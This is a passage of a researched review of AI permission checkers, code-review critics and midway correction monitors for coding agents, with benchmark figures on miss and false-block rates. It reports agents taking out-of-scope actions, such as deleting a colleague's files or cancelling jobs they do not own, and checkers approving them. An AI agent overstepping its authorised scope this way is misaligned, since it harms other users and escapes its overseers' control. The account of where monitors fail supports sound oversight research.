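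The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged a different agent's actions. Codex's Auto-review also had a wider role than usual. It normally reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, but in this study it also had to approve commands that changed things inside the sandbox.

### Stronger models and more context

Switching to a stronger checker model did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from each vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 with Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 with Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of 24 with Claude Code, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on authorised actions from the prompt-injection tasks rose from 23 to 134 of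 224.

The team then tested nine models on the same 227 actions, using one procedure based on Qwen Code's open-source checker. The models missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The setup that best separated the two kinds of action still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

More context didn't help much either. Averaged over the models, the miss rate was 58% when the checker read only the request and the tool calls. It was 62% when the checker also saw the tools' outputs, and 59% when it was also told each target's current attributes, such as owner and status. False blocks did fall, from 25% to 16%. Some models did benefit. Given both kinds of extra context, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 56% of the out-of-scope actions instead of 80%, but GPT-5.6 Luna got worse, missing 53% instead of 36%.

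The explanation lies in the benchmark's reference answers, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The reference answer allows deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Knowing who owned the files would not have shown the checker that the deletion was out of scope, because the user never restricted the task to their own files.

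The checker could not have known the rule, but this only partly excuses its approval of these actions. Under Anthropic's published policy, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and the company gives a guessed job name as an example of something the classifier should block. A checker that followed this policy strictly would have blocked most of the 132 actions. It would also have blocked many correct guesses, because it cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one. If a checker doesn't have the missing rule, making it stricter mostly reduces wrong approvals by blocking more acceptable actions.

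### Stating the rules

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request, giving the permitted scope. For the file-deletion task, it allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to one named part of the software. The sentence gave conditions and did not list the files. The products' own checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

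| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because the checkers judged the actions again. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three separate runs, so a single verdict in an unclear case depends partly on chance. The improvement after the added sentence is much larger than this variation. Both kinds of error also fell, which had not happened with any change of model.

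Extra context became useful only once the rules were stated. Under the common procedure, stating the scope cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs lowered it to 2%, and adding target attributes lowered it to 1%. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the job's owner appears only in the output of an earlier query. Checkers that knew the rule missed 60% of the bad cancellations when they could not read that output and 4% when they could.

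A checker that has to apply a rule about ownership needs a trustworthy way to find out who owns what, but Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier. The company found that including them lowered accuracy on its overeager actions, and Yang's team found that they gave no benefit on average when the rules were missing. Claude Code already makes one exception. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs a status check itself and passes the result to the classifier.

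Codex had a different problem, because its reviewer approved some actions even after rating their authorisation as low. The reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating, so it usually recognised that they were out of scope. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. OpenAI designed Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, and some of these approvals were defensible by that standard, though a user who had just written "only my files" would probably disagree.

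The added sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three products reran the 128 tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with changes to things the agent should have left alone. The share of tasks that ended in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, mainly because it kept trying to write to a memory file, was refused, and left tasks unfinished.

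These are best-case results. The team derived the sentences from the same reference answers it used to label the actions, so every sentence was complete and correct. Real users forget conditions or get them wrong, and nobody has tested how well the checkers work when that happens. The team also didn't measure how often an agent would have to interrupt the user to get the missing rule, which matters because automatic approval was meant to avoid interruptions.

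### Why both sets of results can be right

The 17% miss rate in Anthropic's tests and the 54% in Yang's are compatible because they were measured on different actions. In the tester study, anyone who read the command could see the danger, whereas in AmPermBench the command was usually routine and the harm depended on a condition the user had not mentioned. Ji and colleagues don't dispute Anthropic's figure and attribute the gap between it and their own 81% miss rate to a different workload.

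A checker's overall miss rate depends on how many bad actions are plainly dangerous and how many break an unstated rule. Suppose it misses 11% of the first kind, as in the tester study, and 54% of the second. It then misses about 15% overall if nine in ten bad actions are plainly dangerous, and about 50% if nine in ten break an unstated rule. No one has published the real proportions, which surely differ between a developer working alone and a team that shares servers.

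The rate of false blocks differs for the same reason. If Claude Code's checker blocked 37% of harmless actions in everyday use, it would stop 366 of the 990 in the earlier example, and auto mode would be unusable. Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, found that only about 10% of its sessions contained a denial. Most everyday commands, such as running tests, are clearly acceptable.

Both sets of results also point to the same cause for many errors. When Anthropic examined the misses behind its 17%, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose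 benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Yang's result suggests that this failed because better instructions can't supply a permission the user never spelled out.

For someone deciding whether to use auto mode, its developers' numbers are the better guide if the project is self-contained and the request is clear. On shared systems, where much of what the agent could touch belongs to other people, the AmPermBench numbers are a better guide until someone writes down what the agent may do.

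### Checking what a command does

Even a complete set of rules is of little use if the checker can't tell what a command will do. For example, the command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files left over from building a program, but a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes. If the Makefile is faulty, the same command could delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a checker that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated copy of the working environment), cuts off the network and runs the command. It records what changed and withholds the output from the agent. Software condenses the record, typically from 62.5 kilobytes to under one, into a report of altered files, attempted connections and access to passwords or keys. A model then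 compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the agent gets the output and the changes stay. If it refuses, the harness restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also destroyed a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins. Without the report of what the command had done, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the code instead did not lower that figure.

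With auto mode's built-in classifier, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. Replacing the classifier with Caper inside Claude Code lowered that figure to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the same replacement lowered harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither the agent nor the checker was an Anthropic model, so the comparison tests the design of auto mode and not the product that customers get. The report also depends on a capable checker model. With a weaker one, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

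The study offers some support for giving a separate model the power to block. A rival system, YoloFS, acts more like an adviser, showing the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaving the agent to undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of all 102 still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under Caper. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than having no approval step, partly because an agent cannot take back a password it has already sent.

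Trial runs also have limits. Caper covers only shell commands, and it can restore only the files inside its container. It can't cancel a job on a shared cluster as a trial and then undo the cancellation, so it couldn't test many AmPermBench tasks in real use. And if an agent deleted a colleague's experiment files, the report would list the deletions accurately, but the checker would still need to know whether the user had meant to include those files.

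## How well do critics catch faults in finished work?

Code review is the best-documented case of critics judging finished work. Programmers and coding agents usually submit a finished change as a pull request so that others can examine it before anyone merges it into the shared code.

Reviewing finished work is different from approving a single action. A permission checker holds up the agent while it decides, and often has to predict what a command will do. A code reviewer has the finished code, may be able to run it, and can take longer; Anthropic's takes about 20 minutes on average. A missed bug is also often easier to undo than a wrongly approved action, because the team can take the change back out. But a code reviewer usually writes a list of comments instead of a yes or no, and somebody has to work out whether each comment is right.

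The miss rate is also harder to measure. Testers can label a single action as acceptable or not, but nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real pull request. Companies therefore tend to publish what they can count, such as how many of the critic's comments developers act on and how many merged changes developers later revert.

### Jules, a single-pass critic

Google added a critic to its coding agent, Jules, in August 2025. The first version, described in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025), reads the finished patch and its description and makes one overall judgement, without using any tools. Jules makes the fixes, and the critic can review the revised patch again until it finds no more problems. The user gets the code only after this review ends.

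Google's critic is meant to catch errors that tests can miss, such as code that passes every test but fails on other inputs. Because its comments go to the agent, a false alarm takes up computing time rather than a developer's attention, though it may lead the agent to change correct code. Google gave no catch rates at launch, so the critic's benefit is unknown.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI has published more about its own reviewer, which it trained as part of Codex. By late 2025 the reviewer was checking every pull request in the company's internal repositories (stores of code) and more than 100,000 external ones a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of the reactions to comments were positive.

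These figures suggest that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, since a missed bug produces no comment. The other 47.3% of comments aren't necessarily wrong. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or may put off the fix.

The team also compared how much of the code the reviewer should see. Experienced engineers graded comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff (the list of changed lines), which is the fastest method, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results again. The team added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show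 how much each contributed.

A reviewer that reads beyond the diff should miss fewer bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Suppose a developer changes a function so that it returns prices in cents instead of dollars. The changed lines look fine, but the invoice page, in an unchanged file, still treats the prices as dollars. A reviewer with only the diff can't see this bug. It might also object that the function accepts negative prices, because it can't see that every caller already rules them out.

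Reviewing the code around a change can also turn up old bugs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a review of a change to the storage software TrueNAS that found an existing bug in neighbouring code. The bug was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a case in which this went too far, and the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

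OpenAI came closest to measuring how many bugs a reviewer misses. It tested whether a newer reviewer could find bugs that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs, even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. It did consistently better on human-written code than on code from Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. The test leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed, and those bugs may well be harder to find.

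### Why accept missed bugs?

OpenAI deliberately gave up some catches to get fewer false alarms. Its designers argue that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. (CriticGPT, the company's 2024 code critic, influenced the methods but wasn't suitable for everyday use.) They want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

chance it is right × cost of the bug − cost of checking the comment − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

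Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, a developer needs 15 minutes to check the comment, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 10 lost minutes. If the reviewer is 60% sure the bug is real, the comment saves 17 minutes on average (36 − 15 − 4). If the reviewer is only 20% sure, the comment loses 11 minutes on average. The break-even point is about 36%. For a bug that would take ten hours to fix, it drops to about 4%, so a reviewer should report a possible security hole on much weaker evidence than a minor slip. A comment on style may not be worth posting even if it is certainly correct.

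Checking whether a critic's comment is correct can take more work than it seems. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing a comment as wrong and realising only after an hour of investigation that it was right. Even the experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired as graders found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Their grades, and the reactions of busy developers, are therefore imperfect evidence of which comments were correct.

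Developers can adjust the balance between catching more faults and raising fewer false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer follows instructions that a team stores with its code. In Claude Code, the lowest effort level shows only the most certain findings, and higher levels add less certain ones (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). For the automated checks it uses to train coding models, OpenAI accepts more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no person has to read the false alarms.

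### Anthropic's process for Claude Code

Anthropic uses many other checks alongside its critics. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and people can no longer read all of it closely. In the company's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the steps a change goes through.

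Before there is a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which flags suspicious patterns in code. A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge.

Several agents then search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that pass by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. Any unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge, so these critics have the same power as a permission checker. Customers, however, first got a preview version whose findings neither approved nor blocked a change, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation.

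Next, a classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists billing and the automatic updater among them, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Before the merge, the checks run once more on the latest shared code with the change applied. Many changes then go out behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature off without removing its code. Anthropic's employees try them first, and the public gets them gradually.

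Voting makes the parallel search practical. More searchers find more bugs but also produce more false alarms, which the voters are supposed to remove. Suppose the searchers report 20 possible bugs, of which 8 are real, and each voter judges any report correctly 80% of the time. One voter would keep about 6 real bugs and 2 false alarms, while a majority vote of three would keep about 7 real bugs and 1 false alarm. This gain depends on the voters making different mistakes, which is doubtful when they are all copies of one model. Voting also can't recover a bug that none of the searchers reported.

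Anthropic's March figures fit this account. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. The system found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. The true error rate is probably higher than the 1% figure suggests, because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect.

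Reviewing and fixing can also turn into a loop. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. In paddo's own setup, which has no such limit, reviewers kept finding bugs in one large change round after round, and some of those bugs may have come from the previous round's fixes.

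paddo reports that Anthropic also turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it raises the score. This partly avoids the weakness in OpenAI's test of known bugs, since an incident is a problem that got past all the checks.

### What the fall in reversions can show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is a good sign for the process as a whole. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and it tracks reversions and incidents to check whether reducing human review leads to more breakage.

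The comparison doesn't show how much the critics contributed. Anthropic was already running Code Review on nearly every pull request in March, so the critics were not new in June, and both ends of the comparison probably include AI review. Better tests, better code from the acting agent or a larger share of small, safe changes could also have lowered the rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process" when it cites these figures.

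Reversions are also an imperfect count of bugs. If a new feature misbehaves, the team can turn off its flag or publish a fix, and neither counts as a reversion. The number of reversions can also rise while the share of merges reverted falls. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before.

Anthropic could isolate the critics' effect by running them on every change, hiding their findings for a random selection of low-risk changes, and comparing how many bugs later turned up in each group. OpenAI's evidence doesn't isolate the effect either. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need follow-up bug fixes, but they give no figure or comparison group.

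### Do people rely on AI review too much?

When a reviewer is usually right, people have a reason to stop checking the work themselves. Trębacz said in the talk that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer as verification, and might assume that code it passed was safe to release. OpenAI tracks how many problems get past review as an indirect measure of this reliance, and Trębacz said the problem was "not that prominent now".

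Direct measurements are scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for code-review agents, summarises a controlled study of expert developers who worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews shifted the developers' attention and increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. They also didn't save the developers time or make them more confident. The same paper cites a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

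Neither result proves over-reliance, but over-reliance could plausibly do harm through the shift in attention. If the AI's comments determine where a person looks, a serious bug the AI missed may get less scrutiny than it would have without the review. Researchers could test this directly by giving developers code with a bug the AI had missed, showing only half of them the AI's clean review, and comparing how many in each group found the bug.

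Some evidence suggests that a clean review can miss serious bugs. In 51 cases, paddo had a model from another company review a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed, such as a refund that the software counted twice. These figures are rough because the reviews covered only about ten changes with serious bugs, a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review.

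Over-reliance could also build up slowly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners have written, proposes that people learn to review code by doing it, so if AI does most of the reviewing, fewer people will be able to notice when it is wrong. This theory is based on opinions, and the same study found practitioners divided on whether automated review helps or harms code quality.

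Companies are removing people from some approvals. In March, Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". In November it launched Claude Ship, which can approve changes by itself where a team's written policy allows. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claude Ship* that GitHub had introduced something similar for its Copilot agent in September. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case in which an agent wrote a correction to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review and a documentation reviewer checked it, and Claude Ship approved it in time to merge that evening.

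For changes that need no human approval, safety depends more on whether the policy sorts changes correctly than on how carefully people read them. Anthropic advises most customers to run the approval agent in observe-only mode at first. During that period, a team can compare the agent's decisions with those of its own reviewers, but the comparison means little unless the reviewers decide before reading Claude's comments.

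## When does correcting an agent midway help, and when does it do harm?

A critic that steps in while the agent is still working can rescue a task that was about to fail, but it can also derail an agent that was close to the right answer. Its value depends on how often each happens, and even a critic that predicts failure accurately can derail more tasks than it rescues.

### Recoveries and disruptions

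Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare two runs of the same tasks, one by the agent alone and one with a critic that can intervene. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | No change | Recovery |
| Succeeds without the critic | Disruption | No change |

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic. The disruption rate, d, is the share of the original successes that become failures. Recoveries then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d, so

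change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r > d − p·d, which rearranges to p·(r + d) > d. Intervention therefore helps only when p > d/(r + d). When an agent fails more often, intervention has more failing runs to rescue and fewer successful runs to spoil.

In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, the small open model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the critic. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the critic should help when the failure rate is above a threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. At a failure rate of 89%, the critic should recover about 10.7 of the 89 failures in every 100 tasks and disrupt about 6.2 of the 11 successes, a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

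If the agent fails only 40% of the time and both rates stay the same, then out of 100 tasks the critic recovers 4.8 of the 40 failures but disrupts 33.6 of the 60 successes. The success rate falls by about 29 points, even though the critic performs no worse.

The formula is true by definition, but rates measured in a pilot may not apply later. The 56% is a rough estimate because the agent alone solved only about 5 of the 50 tasks in each run. In the full test on 202 ALFWorld tasks, the critic helped, as predicted from the pilot, but the best version gained only 2.8 points.

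### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic in these tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on the outcomes of earlier tasks. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC for predicting failure was 0.94. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action and let it try again. "Append" let the action stand and added a warning that the critic predicted failure. The team tested both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted to match actual failure rates more closely, which made four versions.

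They tested three agents on ALFWorld, on 100 questions from HotPotQA that require combining facts from several articles, and on 30 general-assistant tasks from GAIA. The table gives each agent's success rate alone and with whichever of the four versions did best:

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
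| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The changes range from a 2.8-point gain to a 30-point loss, and the other versions did even worse on most of these tests. No version beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. The 2.8-point gain is close to the smallest effect the test could detect, so the team treats it as a sign of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the start of tasks that the agent would have solved alone within two steps. One question asked which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent already had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened at once and the agent began to search. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

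A larger critic was no better at predicting failure. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter critic in four ways, and its best AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.936 for the small critic. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data, which came from only two benchmarks.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect predictor could achieve on HotPotQA by counting only the rollbacks on tasks that would otherwise have failed. With no disruptions, the gain is p·r, which was 4.0 to 7.7 points depending on the agent. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. They conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well the agent responds to correction.

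Their numbers support only part of this conclusion. For MiniMax, perfect prediction would have turned a loss of 25.5 points into a gain of 4, so false alarms caused most of the loss. The AUROC didn't reveal them because it does not depend on the cut-off. In one run, Qwen alone answered 58 of 100 HotPotQA questions correctly, yet the critic, when turned on, intervened at least three times on 78 questions. Qwen must have answered at least 36 of those correctly by itself. The disruption rate therefore combines how often the critic interrupts a good run and how often a good run fails once interrupted. A better critic or a stricter cut-off can reduce how often good runs are interrupted.

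The estimated ceiling also applies only to interventions with almost no content. The standard intervention warned the agent that it was likely to fail, without identifying the problem. When the team had the agent's own model write an explanation, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without any intervention. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. These explanations added no new evidence, though, and a critic that had checked a fact or run a test might save far more tasks from failure.

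The separate estimates of r and d for each agent also call for caution. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean a clear gain, but the main results show no gain, so the success rates in the table are safer evidence.

### Predicting whether a correction will help

A failure score estimates what will happen if the agent carries on. To decide whether to intervene, a critic also needs to estimate what will happen after an intervention. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured both on ALFWorld. They replayed runs to a given point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. When the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points. Quitting was best at 48%, typically because even the expert could no longer save the task. These two groups had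 overlapping scores, so no cut-off could separate them.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the measured results of each option instead of on failure alone. They tested it on 300 new tasks, with small open models as agents and GPT-5.4 as the expert. The controller handed 35% of tasks to the expert, and the success rate was 45%. A controller that relied on the failure score handed over 48% of tasks, with a success rate of 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%. The benefit was small on two reasoning benchmarks where the only help available was the model checking its own answer.

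Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how the effect of a correction depends on the step at which it is made. They started with 1,864 runs by two mid-sized open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and AppWorld (where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps). For each run, they went back to every step except the last, inserted a correction and let the agent finish.

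They did this with four kinds of correction, which produced about 82,000 continuations:

- **Reflection:** the agent's own model reviewed its progress towards the goal.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic checked the work against a copy of the environment and, if it found a problem, proposed a better next step.
- **Stronger-model assistance:** a more capable model wrote the next action.
- **Memory-based guidance:** an adviser read a list of mistakes the agent had made on other tasks, then wrote a diagnosis and suggested what to do next.

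All four did harm when the agent didn't need help. On AppWorld runs that had succeeded, a correction at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team then examined 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, all based on the probabilities its model assigns to words. Together they distinguished failing AppWorld runs from successful ones moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that best detected a failing run were not the best at locating the step to correct. When the measures were ranked on each task, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

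One measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives when asked whether its own step is correct. It was among the weakest measures at detecting failure, but the most consistent at predicting where a correction would help. Its predictions were still poor, because within a failed run, its ranking of the steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by actual benefit from memory-based guidance.

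One likely reason for the mismatch is that an agent can be uncertain throughout a hard task, so its uncertainty shows that the task is risky but not which step to correct. The agent's first mistake isn't a reliable guide to when to correct it either. In runs that a correction could save, a judge model usually placed the first error in the last third of the run, while corrections helped most in the middle. In the flight example, the obvious mistake is cancelling the old ticket, but a correction helps the traveller most before the agent buys the new seat.

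### A monitor with a limit on harm

Li and colleagues trained a monitor called VoS (Value of Steering) on the 82,000 results. VoS uses the 14 uncertainty measures to predict how much a correction at each step would change the final score. It corrects a run at most once, using memory-based guidance, and only if the predicted benefit reaches a threshold.

The threshold comes from a "harm budget", which limits how many successful runs the monitor may disturb. Suppose the training data includes 200 runs that succeeded without help, and the budget is 10%. For each run, the team takes the highest benefit that VoS predicts at any step, then sets the threshold so that only 20 of the 200 runs reach it. For each setting, the team chose the budget between 5% and 30% that gave the best score on the training tasks. On new tasks, the monitor can still disturb a larger share of successful runs than the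 budget allows. The budget also counts every disturbed run equally, whether or not the correction makes it fail.

VoS can work during a run or after it. After a run, it looks at all the steps, goes back to the most promising one and has the agent continue from there. Like Caper's trial runs, this works only if the harness can undo everything the agent did after that step.

VoS raised the score in all 12 settings, which covered three benchmarks, two agents, and corrections made either during or after the run. The average gain was 7.8 points. Much of that average comes from Qwen on ALFWorld, which gained 25.9 points with corrections after the run and 18.6 with corrections during it. The other ten settings gained 4.9 points on average. By contrast, correcting every AppWorld run once lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

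Some of the gain came from running part of the task again. To measure this, the team rewound runs to the same steps and let the agent continue with no message. With that effect subtracted, live monitoring raised Gemma's score on AppWorld by 5.1 points and lowered Qwen's by 0.1. Vasudev and colleagues report no such control, so some of their recoveries and disruptions may also be ordinary variation between runs.

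VoS also helped agents that seldom fail. Live monitoring raised Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld from 74.5% to 82.6%. Because Gemma failed only 25.5% of tasks without monitoring, a critic's recovery rate would have to be about three times its disruption rate just to break even. The agents in the HotPotQA test failed 30% to 43% of the time, yet correction helped none of them. The tasks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that correction can help a fairly reliable agent if the advice is substantive and the monitor leaves most good runs alone.

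### Evidence from coding agents

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a midway correction system that Meta tested on its own engineers' work. An observer reads a coding agent's trajectory every few steps, running in the background so that the agent never waits for it. If the observer finds a loop, repeated tool failures or a departure from the user's instructions, it adds advice to the agent's context.

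Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in about 90% of the cases with a single intervention. They counted an agent as recovered if, according to a judge model, it stopped misbehaving and made progress over the next 15 steps, whether or not it completed the task. The figure also lacks a comparison with agents that got no advice, and many errors go away by themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps.

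A 15-day trial is better evidence, because Meta switched the observer on for only half of its traffic. In that half, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% in the other half. Engineers also had to step in 4.2% less often per session, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. These improvements are small, but they come from real work. The trial did not measure whether the resulting code was better.

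Another approach is to stop a failing run and start again. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to predict failure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. When the monitor predicts failure, the same model starts over with an empty context. It can inspect the code changes from the stopped run and apply them if they look useful. The team left out any written summary of the first attempt because such summaries tended to make the new run follow the old reasoning.

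The cut-off was set so that the monitor would stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. An agent that was about to solve a problem can often solve it again after a restart, so these stops do less harm than they might seem to. Restarting with the stopped run's changes kept in place raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without them gave 66.8%, so almost all of the gain came from keeping the earlier work rather than from the second attempt.

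Feedback from tests shows most directly how much a correction's quality matters. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a test from the bug report and another tries to fix the code. If the test fails, the second agent sees the output and revises its fix, but it can't change the test. A wrong test can therefore lead the agent to alter a correct fix.

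Qwen-3.5-35B solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without tests. Its success rate fell to 57.3% with tests written by the same model and rose to 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6. A valid test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the correct solution, but only 22.2% of the tests Qwen wrote did both. The agent and the procedure were the same in both cases, so the quality of the tests determined whether they helped or did harm.

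### Do the results carry over to the strongest agents?

Most of this evidence comes from open models well behind the best of late 2026. The formula applies to any agent, but the recovery and disruption rates need to be measured again for each one.

A critic has less room to improve a stronger agent because there are fewer failures to prevent. If an agent fails only 10% of its tasks, intervention helps overall only if the share of failing runs it rescues is more than nine times the share of successful runs it derails. Stronger agents also tend to fix more of their own errors. Duan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tested seven leading models in interactive coding sessions, found that models with higher success rates needed less correction from users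 (a correlation of −0.92).

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger agents are better at ignoring bad advice, which would lower the disruption rate. MiniMax was by far the most fragile agent in the tests by Vasudev and colleagues, even though it is much larger than Qwen-3-8B. Wang and colleagues tried an earlier method that adds corrective feedback to the prompt and found that it helped a weak coding agent but lowered a strong one's success rate.

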